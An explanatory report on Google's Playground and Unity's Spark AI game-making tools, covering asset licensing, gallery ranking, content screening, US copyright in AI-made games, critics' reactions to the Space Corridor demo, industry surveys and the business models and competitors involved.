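The limit on selling games makes the problem harder because there are no Spark game sales to share with asset sellers. Their payment would have to come from another source, such as Unity's own budget or fees for using Spark. Sellers who offer assets for free would lose no sales revenue, but they may still object to their assets being used.

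#### Training

Putting an artist's fox in a game is different from training an AI model on it. Spark can copy the artist's file into the game without changing the AI model. To train a model, a company uses many examples to adjust it so that it can produce new work of a similar kind. A seller might accept the copying but strongly object to the training, since a trained model could eventually make foxes that compete with hers.

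Default enrolment in Spark does not by itself show that Unity trains models on sellers' assets. Unity's *Can I use assets to train AI models* gives sellers some protection by forbidding customers to train models on anything from the Asset Store, whether on their own computers or by uploading it to an outside service such as the image generator Midjourney. But this rule binds customers and does not settle what Unity itself may do with the assets under its agreement with sellers.

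Unity is more cautious about the data of developers who use its professional AI tools. According to Unity's *cloud dashboard settings*, the option that lets Unity use their data to improve its models is off by default. Even if they turn it on, Unity says it will not use their images, 3D meshes or audio files. This setting isn't exactly comparable to Spark's default, which concerns the use of finished assets in games rather than training, but it shows that Unity can ask for permission first. Sellers could reasonably want a similar written promise covering their own work.

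#### What has changed since October

Unity does not appear to have announced a switch to opt-in enrolment, and it is unclear whether it has publicly answered the objectors. Spark still connected directly to the Asset Store during the closed beta in December.

The main change is Unity's purchase of Synty. Unity now has 70,000 assets of its own to offer, so Spark loses less when an independent seller opts out. This makes it easier for Unity to respect a refusal, but it also weakens the bargaining position of sellers, who now compete with Unity's own art in Unity's store.

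Indie Tooling's *Unity bought Synty. Here's what happens to your POLYGON packs* (2026) reports that existing licences for Synty's art stay in place, but advises Synty's subscribers, and developers who use the rival engine Godot, to read the terms carefully.

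## How games are published, ranked, screened and owned

Creators can apparently keep a finished Playground game private, send friends a link, or publish it in the Explore gallery, Playground's public catalogue. In the joint release, likes and sharing apply to games their makers have made public, so other games can presumably stay private. Sharing by link may be separate from publishing in the gallery, judging by the links on Google Labs' product page. The link to *Snooze Jump*, one of the eight sample games, contains a share code and a long string of random characters, while two of the other links have a gallery label instead.

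Anyone who has a share link of this type can usually open the game, and friends can forward the link to others. If the fox game contains a joke about a colleague, that colleague may eventually play it.

Each sample game has a short listing with its title, genre, number of players, a one-line description and its maker's name. Five of the eight makers have names like "FoolhardyDonkey129", which look like automatic suggestions. People can apparently publish without giving their real names.

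Spark creators can also publish on Unity Play. One early example is *SparkShmup2026*, a shooting game that its maker describes as "fully ai generated, dont ask questions". A label on the game's Unity Play page shows that its maker used the Spark beta and that it was "Created with AI". Visitors can also see the number of plays (three) and leave comments of up to 200 characters. The label matters more here than on Playground because Unity Play also hosts games made without AI.

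### How players find a game

Google and Unity hope that players will like and share public games, which will bring in more players who do the same. Unity Japan's version of the release calls this a virtuous circle. The companies do not explain in the release how much likes or plays count in the gallery's ranking, or whether people or software choose the games that Google highlights.

The ranking method makes a big difference to new creators. If the gallery ranked games by total likes, a racing game with 700 likes from 1,000 plays would sit far above the fox game, with 9 likes from 10 plays, and few visitors would scroll down far enough to see the fox game. Ranking by likes as a percentage of plays would put the fox game first, by 90% to 70%, but those ten plays may all have come from friends of its maker.

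A common compromise is to give every game some imaginary plays with an average rating. With 20 extra plays and 10 extra likes each, the fox game scores 19 ÷ 30, or 63%, and the racing game scores 710 ÷ 1,020, or 70%. If strangers like the fox game as much as her friends did, it will have 90 likes after 100 plays. It will then score 100 ÷ 120, or 83%, and overtake the racing game.

Unity Play shows what can happen without such a correction. Under *SparkShmup2026*, the site recommends ten other games in order of plays, from 2.9 million down to about 255,000. The list includes a rhythm game, so it does not seem to be based much on similarity to a shooting game. A new Spark game could not get onto this list until it had gained about 255,000 plays some other way.

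A user's Google Play Games profile provides her name for leaderboards and multiplayer matches, but in the release the companies do not mention a way to follow a creator and hear about her next game.

Leaderboards are easy to add to a game, but cheating is hard to prevent. A browser game runs on the player's own device, so someone who knows a little programming may be able to change the score before the device sends it to Google. One defence is to reject impossible scores, such as 5,000 on a level where the only points come from three coins worth 100 each. But the AI would have to work out the maximum score for every game, and update it whenever the creator adds a coin.

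Matchmaking is difficult for most new games because they have few players. If 60 people a day open a multiplayer game at random times, and each waits two minutes for an opponent, the chance that somebody else arrives in that time is about 8%. A small multiplayer game therefore works much better when friends arrange to play together.

Google's promised promotion across its network could solve this for a few games. The companies describe the partnership as an unusually strong boost for creators who want to bring their work to market, but they do not name the products where the games will appear. YouTube and the Google Play store would be obvious choices, but many of their users live outside the United States or are under 18 and could not open a Playground game they saw there.

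### Safety checks and age limits

The joint release does not explain what content Google forbids, when it checks games, or what happens to games that fail. The product page has a link to Playground's help centre and another for reporting legal issues. Unity Play has a link for complaints under the Digital Services Act, a European Union law that requires websites to let people report illegal content.

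A company can screen an AI-made game by refusing a prompt, examining the pictures and code that the AI produces, reviewing the game when its maker asks to publish it, and responding to player reports. Checking prompts takes few resources but misses a lot, because a harmless prompt can lead to an offensive picture. Player reports catch material that software misses, but only after someone has seen it.

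Games are harder to screen than pictures because their content can depend on what the player does. Someone could make the fox game show an abusive message only after the player has collected the coins in a certain order. A game with ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 possible routes, and trying each for one minute would take about 17 hours. A reviewer can search the code for the message, but could miss it if the program assembles it from separate letters. If the creator edits the game after publishing it, the company also has to check the new version, because the edit could add abusive content.

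Screening is also likely to reject games that follow the rules. If people submitted 10,000 games in a week and 100 broke the rules, an automatic check that caught 95% of the bad games and wrongly flagged 2% of the good ones would stop 95 bad games and 198 good ones. About two-thirds of the rejected games would have broken no rules. These numbers are invented, but wrongful rejections can outnumber correct ones whenever bad games are rare. Creators therefore need to learn why a game failed and have a way to appeal, and ideally they should be able to keep the game privately while they fix it.

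Playground's age limit applies to players as well as creators, since Google Labs lists no separate rule for people who only play. Unity Play shows the notice "Unity Play is 18+" beside the button that starts the game. It is unclear how strictly either company checks a visitor's age.

An adults-only site does not necessarily allow adult content. The age limit probably has more to do with the extra duties that come with young users. American law, for instance, requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from children under 13. The limit also excludes much of the natural audience, since several of Google's sample games, such as a spelling puzzle and an octopus adventure, would suit a ten-year-old. Under these rules, children are not supposed to play even the games their parents make for them.

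### What the terms let Google and Unity do

Google Labs advertises Playground to users with the line "It's your game, you make the rules." The line is about creative freedom and does not settle who owns the game.

A website's terms usually deal with ownership and permission separately. For example, Google's *Privacy & Terms* (2017), which Google replaced in 2020, let users keep any intellectual property rights they held in their content but gave Google a worldwide licence to host, copy and modify it, among other things. A company needs some permission like this to run a game site, because it has to copy the game to its servers and may have to adapt it for phones. The important question is what else the licence might allow, such as putting the fox in an advertisement.

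In its general terms from May 2024, Google keeps the same basic division and promises not to claim ownership of original content that its services generate for users. Google and Unity both apply additional terms to some products and services, so Playground and Spark could have rules that differ from the general ones.

According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a second-hand summary from a site that compares companies' terms, Unity and its chosen partners can use and modify what people submit to its services, including project files, without paying, in connection with running the platform. Creators should check Unity's exact wording before relying on this, especially the limits on what the material can be used for.

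It is also unclear whether the companies may train AI models on Playground and Spark games. According to the notice for FX, another group of AI tools from Google Labs, Google collects users' interactions, the tools' outputs, usage information and feedback, and uses this data to improve and develop its products and machine-learning technologies. Google may not apply similar rules to Playground, but if it does, the fox game and every prompt behind it could help Google build a better game-making AI. The record of edits may be more useful than the game itself, because it shows what people disliked and how they wanted it fixed.

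Google could also close Playground, which it still calls an experiment. Under its general terms, Google gives reasonable notice by email before it ends a service, except in urgent cases, and offers users a chance to export their content. An exported game might not be much use on its own. The fox could probably still run and jump, but the leaderboard would stop working if it depended on Google's servers.

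### Copied characters and designs

In the blog post that Takahashi quotes, Bromberg wrote that asking AI to "regurgitate an already invented game" does not make anyone the next Hideo Kojima, the Japanese game designer. His point was about creativity, but such a game may also break the law.

American copyright law does not protect the rules of a game, so anyone may make a game in which falling blocks complete rows and disappear. But in a 2012 case over *Tetris*, a federal court in New Jersey ruled against a company that had also copied the look of the original, including the design of its pieces and the size of its board. A Playground user can therefore make a game about jumping on enemies, but using Mario as the character could infringe copyright.

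She can also infringe by accident. If she asks for a cheerful plumber who jumps on turtles, an image model may draw something very close to Nintendo's Mario. Copyright infringement does not require intent, so her innocence might reduce the damages but would not excuse the copying. She would notice a resemblance to Mario, but she might not recognise a character from a game she has never played.

Google's position is less certain. US law shields websites from damages for material that their users upload, if the sites remove it promptly after a valid complaint and meet several other conditions. Lawmakers wrote this rule in 1998 for sites that store other people's files. Playground also produces the pictures, so a copyright owner could argue that Google made the copy itself. Disney and Universal made a similar argument in June 2025, when they sued Midjourney over pictures of their characters.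 Even if Google avoids liability, the user who published the game may still be liable.

There appears to be no documented case of a copied game in the Explore gallery. The names of two of Google's sample games, *Truth Ninja* and *Pitfalls*, recall the older games *Fruit Ninja* and *Pitfall!*. But *Truth Ninja* is a trivia game and *Pitfalls* is about stacking skyscrapers, so only the titles seem to be similar. Copyright does not cover titles, although trademark law may.

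One of the ten games that Unity Play recommends has a Chinese title that roughly means "Pixel Naruto", after the Japanese comic, and has had more than 885,000 plays. It is unclear whether its maker had permission, and there is no sign that the game came from Spark. If it is unlicensed, Unity has been recommending a game that could be removed after a complaint.

### What US copyright law protects in an AI-made game

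A promise from Google not to claim a user's game does not create a copyright in it. Copyright in the United States requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. The court did not decide how much a person who uses AI as a tool has to contribute to count as the author.

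The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone, with the technology then available, do not give a user enough control to make them the author of the result. The same prompt can produce many different pictures, so the AI determines most of the details. Writing more prompts does not change this, since copyright protects creative choices rather than effort.

Some artists disagree, including Jason Allen, who sued the US Copyright Office in 2024 after it refused to register his award-winning picture. Allen says he used at least 624 prompts to make it. A Playground user may similarly reject dozens of versions before she gets the game she wants. The Office says that choosing among the AI's results is different from creating them.

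But a person can own the parts she contributes. In 2023, the Office protected the text of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* and the arrangement of its words and pictures, but not the individual pictures, which came from Midjourney. In January 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image combining many AI-generated pieces, but the protection covers only the maker's selection and arrangement of them.

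If the maker of the fox game drew her own fox and the tool let her upload it, the parts of her game would probably have these positions.

| Part of the game | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|
| The rule that three coins open a gate | No copyright, because it is a rule |
| The wording of her prompts | Hers if it is creative enough, but this does not cover the game that results |
| The fox she drew | Hers, as far as players can still recognise her drawing in the game |
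| The forest, music and code that the AI produced | Probably no copyright if she contributed only prompts |
| Her choice and arrangement of levels | Possibly hers, but not the AI-made pieces inside them |
| A gate from the Unity Asset Store | Stays with the seller, who licenses it to users |

The level layout is the hardest part to judge. If she asks for "a fun forest level", the AI makes the creative choices. If she draws a map showing every ledge and coin, and the AI follows it exactly, she has a much better claim to the layout. A prompt that gives the position of each ledge might have the same effect, but the courts have not settled this.

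Little of this matters to someone who makes a game for her friends. But if the game becomes popular, a rival might be free to copy the forest and music, though not her fox. She would have a stronger claim if she rewrote some of the code or redrew the forest by hand, but Playground and Spark are meant for people who don't want to do that work.

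## What the first demonstrations and games show

By early December 2026, there was little public evidence of how good the games made with Playground and Unity Spark were, and most of it came from Google and Unity themselves. Critics wrote most about *Space Corridor*, a science-fiction shooting game from Unity's launch video for Spark.

### The *Space Corridor* video

The video is about two friends, Theo and Mari. It opens with a text chat in which Theo asks Mari about the game she has always wanted to make, and whether she has tried Spark. Walker (2026), in *Unity Spark Promises To Let You Vibe Code Your ‘Dream Game’*, an opinion piece for the games site Kotaku, describes the rest in detail. ("Vibe coding" means making software by telling an AI what you want, usually without reading the code.)

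1. Mari types six words, asking for a corridor shooter set in space. In a corridor shooter, the player fights through a series of narrow passages.
2. Spark offers artist-made assets for a "Station K-7 holdout corridor", including scenery, a player character and objects to hide behind. The friends add them to the project, and a soldier appears in a large blue corridor.
3. Theo adds a drone. Mari would rather have aliens, so a grey alien replaces the drone and staggers towards the soldier when they start the game.
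4. Theo wants the alien to explode. The soldier shoots it, and it disappears without an explosion.
5. Theo asks for a tool to control the lighting, and Spark produces a menu of presets. "Work Lights" is bright, for editing, "Blackout" imitates a power failure, and "Shore Leave" is warm and cosy.
6. Flowcharts and screens full of asset descriptions flash past in about seven seconds.
7. Mari decides that the game is ready. The friends share it, and it becomes an instant hit.

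According to *Google and Unity Introduce AI Game Creation Platforms* (Orwell, 2026), Unity made the video to demonstrate real-time collaboration. It is therefore the clearest sign yet that Unity intends several people to edit a Spark game at once. But Theo and Mari take turns, so the video doesn't show what happens if they both change the alien at the same time.

The advertisement shows about five requests, but it was edited, so the game may have needed more. Walker notices that the soldier can already shoot, although neither friend has asked for that. Spark may add shooting automatically when someone asks for a shooter, or Unity may have cut the prompts that added it.

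The lighting menu is the most promising part because it lets users adjust a game without writing a new prompt for each change. If a user can ask for a slider that controls the height of a jump, she can try ten heights in a minute without risking that the AI changes something else each time. The video shows such controls working only for lights, which are easy to change because they don't usually affect the rules of a game.

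The missing explosion is a more ordinary fault. Theo's request needs two actions:

```
when a shot hits the alien:   show an explosion, remove the alien
```

In the video, only the second one happens. The drone in the finished game has a similar problem, because it doesn't visibly react when the soldier shoots it. If a drone takes ten shots to destroy and the first nine have no visible effect, the player can't tell whether she is hitting it. Neither fault would necessarily produce an error message, so someone has to notice it and ask for a repair. Each would probably take one more prompt to fix, so it is strange that Unity left them in its advertisement.

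### What the critics disliked

Some criticism is about the quality of this game, and some would apply to any game made with generative AI. Critics often make both kinds of criticism in the same paragraph.

Walker's complaints are mostly about quality. He calls the walking animation "abysmal" and the soldier and drone generic, and he thinks the video could serve as a warning against using AI in game development. He also admits that Kotaku is not fond of generative AI, but anyone can watch the video and see that the explosion is missing.

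In Aftermath, another games site, Plunkett is even harsher about the look of the game. He dislikes the models and textures, which came from the Unity Asset Store, but he mainly blames the animation and the way the lighting comes in. If he is right, the weak point is how Spark puts the art together. For example, if a soldier's walking animation suits a speed of 1.5 metres per second but the game moves him at 3 metres per second, his feet will slide along the floor, however good the model and the animation are.

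Plunkett also objects to Unity's choice of a corridor shooter. The choice is sensible in that viewers understand a shooter immediately and the Asset Store has plenty of soldier assets. But it fits badly with the promise that Spark will help people make the games they feel are missing, because many space shooters already exist.

GamesRadar+'s *Asking the AI to reproduce a game that has already been made* objects that a Spark game will at the very least be an "asset flip" without much visual identity. An asset flip is a game assembled quickly from ready-made assets, with little original work. People were making these long before Spark, so the objection is really to careless assembly. The developers of *Dispatch* used Synty's ready-made art, which suggests that a game made this way can still have its own character. But they had the full Unity editor or another engine, and could change whatever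 they liked. It is unclear how far Spark users can alter the models they pick.

Other objections would remain even if *Space Corridor* looked wonderful. Plunkett considers Spark an insult to everyone who has tried to learn how to make a game. He also argues that however much AI companies improve their products, the results will still look bad because they are "without any kind of soul or spark". This is a weak argument against *Space Corridor* in particular, since human artists made the art he is looking at. GamesRadar+ makes the better argument that people become creative through the process of making something, which nobody can skip. On this view, getting a good game from a single prompt would not be an achievement.

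In *The best thing you can do for the future of videogames*, Cook (2026) develops a gentler version of this idea. He describes a small painting his mother posted him after she had been practising watercolours, and argues that game development needs this kind of hobby culture and does not need AI. Cook and Bromberg would both like more people to make games. Bromberg thinks it is mainly the difficulty of the tools that stops them, while Cook is more concerned with whether people feel free to make something small and imperfect.

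Playground could partly serve Cook's purpose, because a user can make a silly game for a friend and send her a link. The game would be less like the postcard, though, since his mother's painting was also a result of her practice. Whether a Playground user gets any practice depends on how she uses it. If she works out why the fox can't reach the third coin, she learns a little about designing levels, even if the AI writes the code, but she probably doesn't if she just types a prompt and forwards the result.

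### Bromberg's case for Spark

In the blog post that Plunkett quotes, Bromberg calls games the last major kind of entertainment that "nearly everyone consumes but almost nobody creates", and says that Unity would like to help change that. Besides the experienced players who know what a genre lacks, he has in mind graphic artists who can't code and modders, people who alter existing games and may now want to create their own. All of them have ideas and some relevant skill, and Spark is supposed to supply what they lack.

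He expects this to take effort. In the blog post that Takahashi quotes, he follows his remark about Kojima by saying that retyping the first paragraph of *War and Peace* doesn't make anyone Tolstoy. He repeated both comparisons in an interview with Game File, a games news outlet. Orwell quotes him there as saying that Spark "is not going to be for everyone", since many people lack "the patience and ambition to make something real". He added that he was not belittling people who enjoy getting a whole game from one prompt. Unity does not appear to have answered the specific complaints about *Space Corridor*, and these remarks are the closest it has come to replying to the critics.

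Plunkett responds to the imbalance by saying that he listens to music every day but has never recorded an album, and watches films every week but has never made one. An album is a high standard, though. Most people have sung at a party, filmed a birthday on a phone or written a funny message, and Bromberg is right that there is no equally casual way to make a game. But he exaggerates when he says that almost nobody creates games. Scratch, a free system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which children build programs from coloured blocks, has more than 100 million registered accounts, and many of its users make games. Plunkett also mentions *Roblox* and Nintendo's *Game Builder Garage* as existing ways to make something with friends.

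The two halves of Bromberg's case are also in tension. If ordinary people are to make games as casually as they film a birthday, which takes thirty seconds and no ambition, most of them will want a quick result, and Playground suits them better than Spark. If Spark is for people with patience and ambition, it will reach far fewer of them. That may be a good business, but it would leave most of the imbalance in place.

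*Space Corridor* is a poor example of sustained work. Mari has been planning her game for years, yet she accepts the first assets Spark offers and publishes a game in which the drone doesn't react to bullets. The video spends seven seconds on flowcharts and asset lists, the only part that resembles the patient work Bromberg describes. Walker jokes, at Unity's expense, that these screens look much more like hard work than vibe coding, but they are the best evidence in the video for Bromberg's side. A designer with a thousand hours of experience would probably want to see five minutes of those screens, and perhaps see Mari use them to fix the drone.

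GamesRadar+ finds a similar contradiction in Spark's tagline, "Prompt it. Perfect it. Publish it", which it takes to suggest a very quick route to a finished game. This is a little unfair, because perfecting the game is one of the three steps. The tagline doesn't indicate how long that step takes, but the video makes it look very short.

### Hands-on tests

There appear to be no independent hands-on reviews of Playground or Spark from October to early December 2026 that list the prompts, the number of attempts and the faults. Reports from those months mostly describe the companies' announcements and videos.

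This isn't surprising for Spark, because only invited users could try it. It is harder to explain for Playground, which had been open to American adults for two months. Needing a subscription to create games may have put some reviewers off, and much of the games press works outside the United States.

What can be learned from the available examples is therefore limited.

| Example | Who chose to show it | Number of prompts | What seems to work | Known faults |
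|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Space Corridor* (Spark) | Unity | About five shown, real total unknown | Moving, shooting, changing the lights | Missing explosion, poor walking animation, no reaction from the drone |
| *SparkShmup2026* (Spark) | A beta user | Unknown | Its maker managed to publish it | None reported, but it had only three plays |
| Eight sample games (Playground) | Google | Unknown | Several genres, including 3D | None reported |

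*SparkShmup2026* is the only Spark game that clearly comes from an ordinary user. On its Unity Play page, its maker calls it a "shoot'em'up", a genre in which the player usually steers a small craft and fires at waves of enemies. The genre suits a first attempt because its rules are simple and well known. The maker's claim that AI generated all of it may refer only to the code, since Spark normally takes its art from the Asset Store. The game shows that at least one person has got from Spark's editor to a public page, but one game with three plays is too little evidence to judge whether beta users are doing the sustained work that Bromberg hopes for.

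The games on the Google Labs page sound quite varied, but Google chose them. If users had made 10,000 games and only one in a hundred was any good, Google would still have had 100 good ones to pick from. The samples give an idea of what Playground can produce, but they are little guide to what a new user should expect on her first evening.

Google's slogan on the same page, "If you can think it, you can play it", would be fairly easy to test. A reviewer could write one prompt for a common type of game, such as the fox collecting coins, and another for a game with an unusual rule, such as letting the fox move only while the music is silent. She would try each prompt ten times, count the follow-up prompts needed to get a working game, and write down every fault. The unusual game matters because the AI has probably learned from thousands of platform games but few or none with that rule.

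Repeated attempts matter because the same prompt can give different games. Three good games from three prompts don't show that Playground nearly always works, since a tool that works only 37% of the time would produce the same result about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). By the same one-in-twenty standard, ten successes in ten attempts would suggest a success rate above about 74%. A single disappointing game would be equally weak evidence against Playground.

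### The promoter on Unity's payroll

On 8 December, in *Weird! Unity forgets to mention the person promoting its latest generative AI*, Kerr (2026) reported in the trade publication Vertical Slice that Unity had failed to mention that a person promoting Spark was on its payroll. Kerr sarcastically called this an "oversight". The complaint is more serious than its joking tone suggests, because people who recommend a product have more influence when there are few independent tests of it.

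It is unclear whether Unity has replied, or whether the promoter had disclosed the connection elsewhere. Disclosure would matter because an employee whose profile names Unity misleads fewer people than someone who appears to be an independent game-maker praising a new tool.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American advertising rules, expects people who endorse a product to disclose any connection with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much it trusts them. Employment is a standard example, and the company can be responsible as well as the endorser. Someone on Unity's payroll may honestly like Spark even if they don't disclose their job, and probably knows it better than most reviewers do. But viewers need to know about the job to decide how much weight to give the praise, and a demonstration by this person should count as Unity's own material.

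### What game developers think of generative AI

The hostile reception of *Space Corridor* was typical of a wider mood. The organisers of the Game Developers Conference, a large annual industry event, surveyed about 2,300 people who work in games for a report in January 2026. Of these, 52% said generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, up from 30% a year earlier and 18% the year before that. Only 7% said the effect was positive.

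Still, 36% of respondents in the same survey said they used generative AI tools in their own work. The figure was 30% at game studios and 58% among people in areas such as publishing and marketing. These answers don't necessarily conflict, since a programmer might find AI useful for looking things up and still think it is bad for the industry, for example because she expects studios to hire fewer artists.

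With 2,300 respondents, random error would be only about two percentage points either way. Self-selection is a bigger concern, because people with strong feelings about AI may be more likely to fill in a survey. This bias could affect the 52%, but it would have to have changed a great deal in two years to explain the rise from 18%. The survey also came out nine months before Google and Unity announced their partnership, and it measured how professionals felt about AI in general. Many of them may mind a hobby tool less, or more, than AI in their own studio.

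Opposition has also become more organised. In November, Kerr (2026) reported in *GenAI does not create, it appropriates* on a manifesto from European video game unions that demands regulation of generative AI. The unions call its use in games "not inevitable" and reject the idea that developers have to accept it. The manifesto states the unions' position, so it can't be used to work out what share of their members agree.

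Artist-made assets alone can't solve the problem the unions raise with the word "appropriates." Kerr found in October that far from all Asset Store sellers were happy to take part in Spark. Even if they all were, Spark would still rely on AI models to write the code, and companies train such models on huge amounts of other people's work. Developers who object to that training will object to Spark however well Unity pays for the art.

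### Players and AI labels on Steam

Players may care less than developers do. Steam, the largest shop for PC games, is the best place to check. Its owner, Valve, has required developers since January 2024 to disclose generative AI content on a game's store page. Players also leave millions of positive or negative reviews on Steam, which should show whether the labels hurt a game's reviews.

The evidence seems to consist mostly of individual cases, with conflicting results. *Arc Raiders*, a 2025 shooting game, disclosed its use of AI tools and included computer-generated speech based on hired actors' voices. The site Eurogamer gave it two stars out of five, largely because of those voices, but players' reviews on Steam were very positive and the game sold millions of copies. *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, which came out a few weeks later, also disclosed AI content and got mixed reviews. Many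 players complained about pictures that looked AI-made, but many also disliked the story mode, so the AI disclosure can't fully explain the mixed reviews. The two games show that disclosing AI use isn't enough to make a game fail if people enjoy it.

Following games whose developers added an AI label after release would be a better test of the label's effect on reviews than comparing average scores across all of Steam. If games with the label averaged 70% positive reviews and other games averaged 80%, the difference might only mean that people with small budgets use AI more often. Suppose instead that a single game had 80% positive reviews from 500 players before the label and 72% from 500 players afterwards. A drop that large would be unlikely to happen by chance, although a bad update in the same week could also cause it.

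Reviews have another weakness as a measure. Steam accepts them only from people who have the game, so a player who sees the label and decides not to buy can't leave a negative one. In principle, a label could halve a game's sales without changing its score, or even raise the score if the people who stayed away were the ones most likely to complain. Sales before and after the disclosure would therefore be more informative.

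None of these cases closely resembles Playground or Spark. *Arc Raiders* was made by a large professional team that used AI for part of the work and had to persuade people to pay for the game. Playground's games are free to try in a browser, and visitors already know that AI helped to make them, so players who strongly dislike AI are unlikely to visit. Other players will probably judge a game by whether it is fun, and a drone that doesn't react to being shot may bother them much more than an AI label.

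## The business case, the competitors and the creator target

Unity makes most of its money from advertising in mobile games, not from its engine. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $622 million, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unity posts first profit since its IPO as Vector grows 126%* (2026). Grow, its advertising division, brought in $457 million, up 44% from a year earlier. Create, the division that includes the engine, brought in $165 million, up 8%. Unity made a profit of $122 million, its first quarterly profit since it went public in 2020, but it lost $248 million over the first nine months of the year.

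### How Unity could earn money from Spark

A studio with a new game can pay Unity to advertise it inside other games. Unity's advertising system, Vector, tries to pick players who are likely to install the game and spend money in it. Unity keeps part of the studio's payment and passes the rest to the developer whose game showed the ad. More games therefore give Unity more places to put ads and more customers for them.

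Bromberg made roughly this argument to investors in November, according to Williams (2026) in *What Unity Software (U) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. Unity had already argued a year earlier that AI tools for any creator would make its advertising business more important, as AllMind's *Q3 2025 Unity Software Inc Earnings Call* records.

To support this, Bromberg also cited a 25% increase in Unity's daily users since early August, when the company opened its authoring platform to coding agents. That is a big increase for three months, but some of it may have come from students, since many courses that teach Unity start again in September. It also came before Spark's closed beta, so it isn't evidence of how Spark users will behave.

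Most Spark users would make poor advertising customers. A studio might pay $3 to gain a player because it expects to earn more than that from the player. The maker of the fox game earns nothing from a new player, so she has no commercial reason to pay for one. Unless users like her move on to the full engine and start selling games, Spark gives Unity more places to show ads but hardly any advertisers.

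Those places may not be worth much either. If an advertiser pays $10 for every 1,000 ads and the fox game shows one ad per play, 200 plays bring in $2. At that rate, Spark games would have to show about 460 million ads a quarter to add 1% to the advertising division's revenue, even if Unity kept all the money.

Subscriptions look more promising. Unity has not announced prices, but its finance chief, Jarrod Yahes, told investors it plans to offer free and paid subscriptions, with usage charges and advertising as well. If 100,000 people paid $10 a month, Unity would receive $3 million a quarter, less than 2% of what Create earns now. A million subscribers would bring in $30 million a quarter, or 18%, which would be a real improvement for a division that Unity expects to grow by only 4% to 6% in the fourth quarter.

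Nathan Naidu, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by Slashdot, also thinks Spark could help Unity's game-development business by broadening its base of creators. He estimated that this business made up about a third of Unity's sales. By the third quarter, its share had fallen to 27% because advertising had grown much faster.

Yahes also mentioned possible revenue from Asset Store content that people use in Spark. Unity usually takes a 30% commission, or $3 on a $10 sale. Since buying Synty, it can keep the whole $10 when a customer chooses a Synty model. This gives Unity a reason to have Spark's AI suggest Synty models before other sellers' models. There is no evidence that it does this, but independent sellers would have good reason to ask how the AI chooses.

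Kerr notes that Synty also sells its art through its own shop, for use in Unity and rival engines. The purchase could therefore bring in some money even if Spark fails.

### Why Google might want a game-making site

Google does not appear to have given a financial reason for building Playground. The platform could bring in subscriptions, since people probably needed Google One to create games at launch. A million new subscribers to the $20-a-month Pro plan would add $240 million a year, or 0.06% of the roughly $400 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had in 2025.

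Playground is probably more valuable to Google as a reason for people to keep their subscriptions. Someone who pays for an AI plan to get help with emails may cancel after a few months, but she has more to lose by cancelling if she also has six half-finished games on Playground.

Google also competes with Roblox and TikTok for people's time. YouTube has offered small free games, called Playables, since 2024, and in late 2025 it began testing a tool that let selected creators make them from prompts. Playground extends this idea to a wider group. People who play a friend's racing game on Playground spend that time on a Google site, with a Google Play Games profile. Google could later sell advertising around these games, although it has not announced plans to do so.

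Games also give people a reason to use Gemini more. Making one can take dozens of requests for code, pictures and music, while a chatbot user may ask one question and leave. The extra use benefits Google only if subscriptions cover the computing costs, which is presumably one reason for the weekly tokens.

*Unity Climbs 4% as Google Partnership Opens Game Creation to Non-Coders* (Moadel, 2026) describes Playground as a free game builder and Spark as a possible paid upgrade. This model is common, but it doesn't fit the launch terms very well. If creators already pay Google for Playground, Unity would be asking some of them to buy a second subscription. The companies could instead sell one subscription for both tools, but they would have to agree on how to divide the revenue.

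### What the companies have settled about money

Unity told investors in November that the partnership is not exclusive, so Google could add another company's engine to Playground, and Unity could offer Spark through another company's website. Unity also said it plans to launch Spark fully in 2027, so the closed beta is probably all that most people will see of the integrated platform "later this year".

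The companies still haven't published how they share revenue, or who pays for the computing when someone in the United States reaches Spark through Playground. That computing could be expensive. If a creator asks for 60 changes and each uses 80,000 tokens, at $2 per million tokens, her game costs $9.60 to make. If the game's only revenue is one ad per play, at $10 per 1,000 ads, it needs 960 plays to cover that cost, and *SparkShmup2026* had three. Unity's plan to charge for use makes sense because a free service would lose money on most creators unless AI became much cheaper.

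Neither company appears to have announced any pay for creators. On Playground, creators can get likes, places on leaderboards and perhaps promotion by Google. That is enough for someone who makes a birthday game for a friend, but much less attractive to a designer who spends three months on a racing game.

### How the platform compares with Roblox and Meta

Roblox and Meta introduced new tools before Google did, Roblox with Build in July 2026 and Meta with Horizon Create and Horizon Studio in September. Both companies' platforms already had players, creators and ways to pay those creators.

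Roblox is a service where people play, mostly with friends, in games made by other users. For years its main creation tool has been Roblox Studio, a free desktop program in which creators place objects and write code. An AI assistant can do some of this work from prompts. Meta's Horizon is similar but smaller. It began in virtual reality and has shifted towards phones. Its creators have also had AI tools for generating objects, sounds and code.

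The table covers the established rules of each service. Build and Meta's newer tools may have some rules of their own.

| Service | How people make games | Minimum age | Where people play | Pay for creators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Prompts | 18 | Browsers, in the United States | None announced |
| Unity Spark | Prompts and ready-made art | 18 on both publishing sites | Browsers, through Playground or Unity Play | None announced |
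| Roblox | Desktop editor, code and AI help | Open to children | Roblox's app on phones, computers and consoles | A share of players' spending |
| Meta Horizon | Editor, code and AI help | 13 for ordinary accounts | Phones, browsers and headsets | Sales inside games, and bonuses |

Creator pay is the clearest difference. Roblox players buy a currency called Robux, which costs roughly $10 per 1,000 on the Roblox website. If a player spends 1,000 Robux on an item in a game, the developer usually receives 700. The developer can exchange those for $2.66 at the rate Roblox set in September 2025, $0.0038 per Robux. Developers' shares totaled $923 million in 2024, though developers often complain that they keep too little. Meta has relied more on bonuses, and in February 2025 it announced a $50 million fund for Horizon creators.

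A developer must collect 30,000 Robux, worth $114, before exchanging any for cash. Most hobbyists never get that far, but they may still value the chance to earn money.

Age matters almost as much. More than half of Roblox's users in 2020 were under 13, and although its audience has since aged, children and teenagers are still a large part of it. A 14-year-old can make an obstacle course for her friends on Roblox but can't legitimately make one on Playground, however easy Google's tool is to use.

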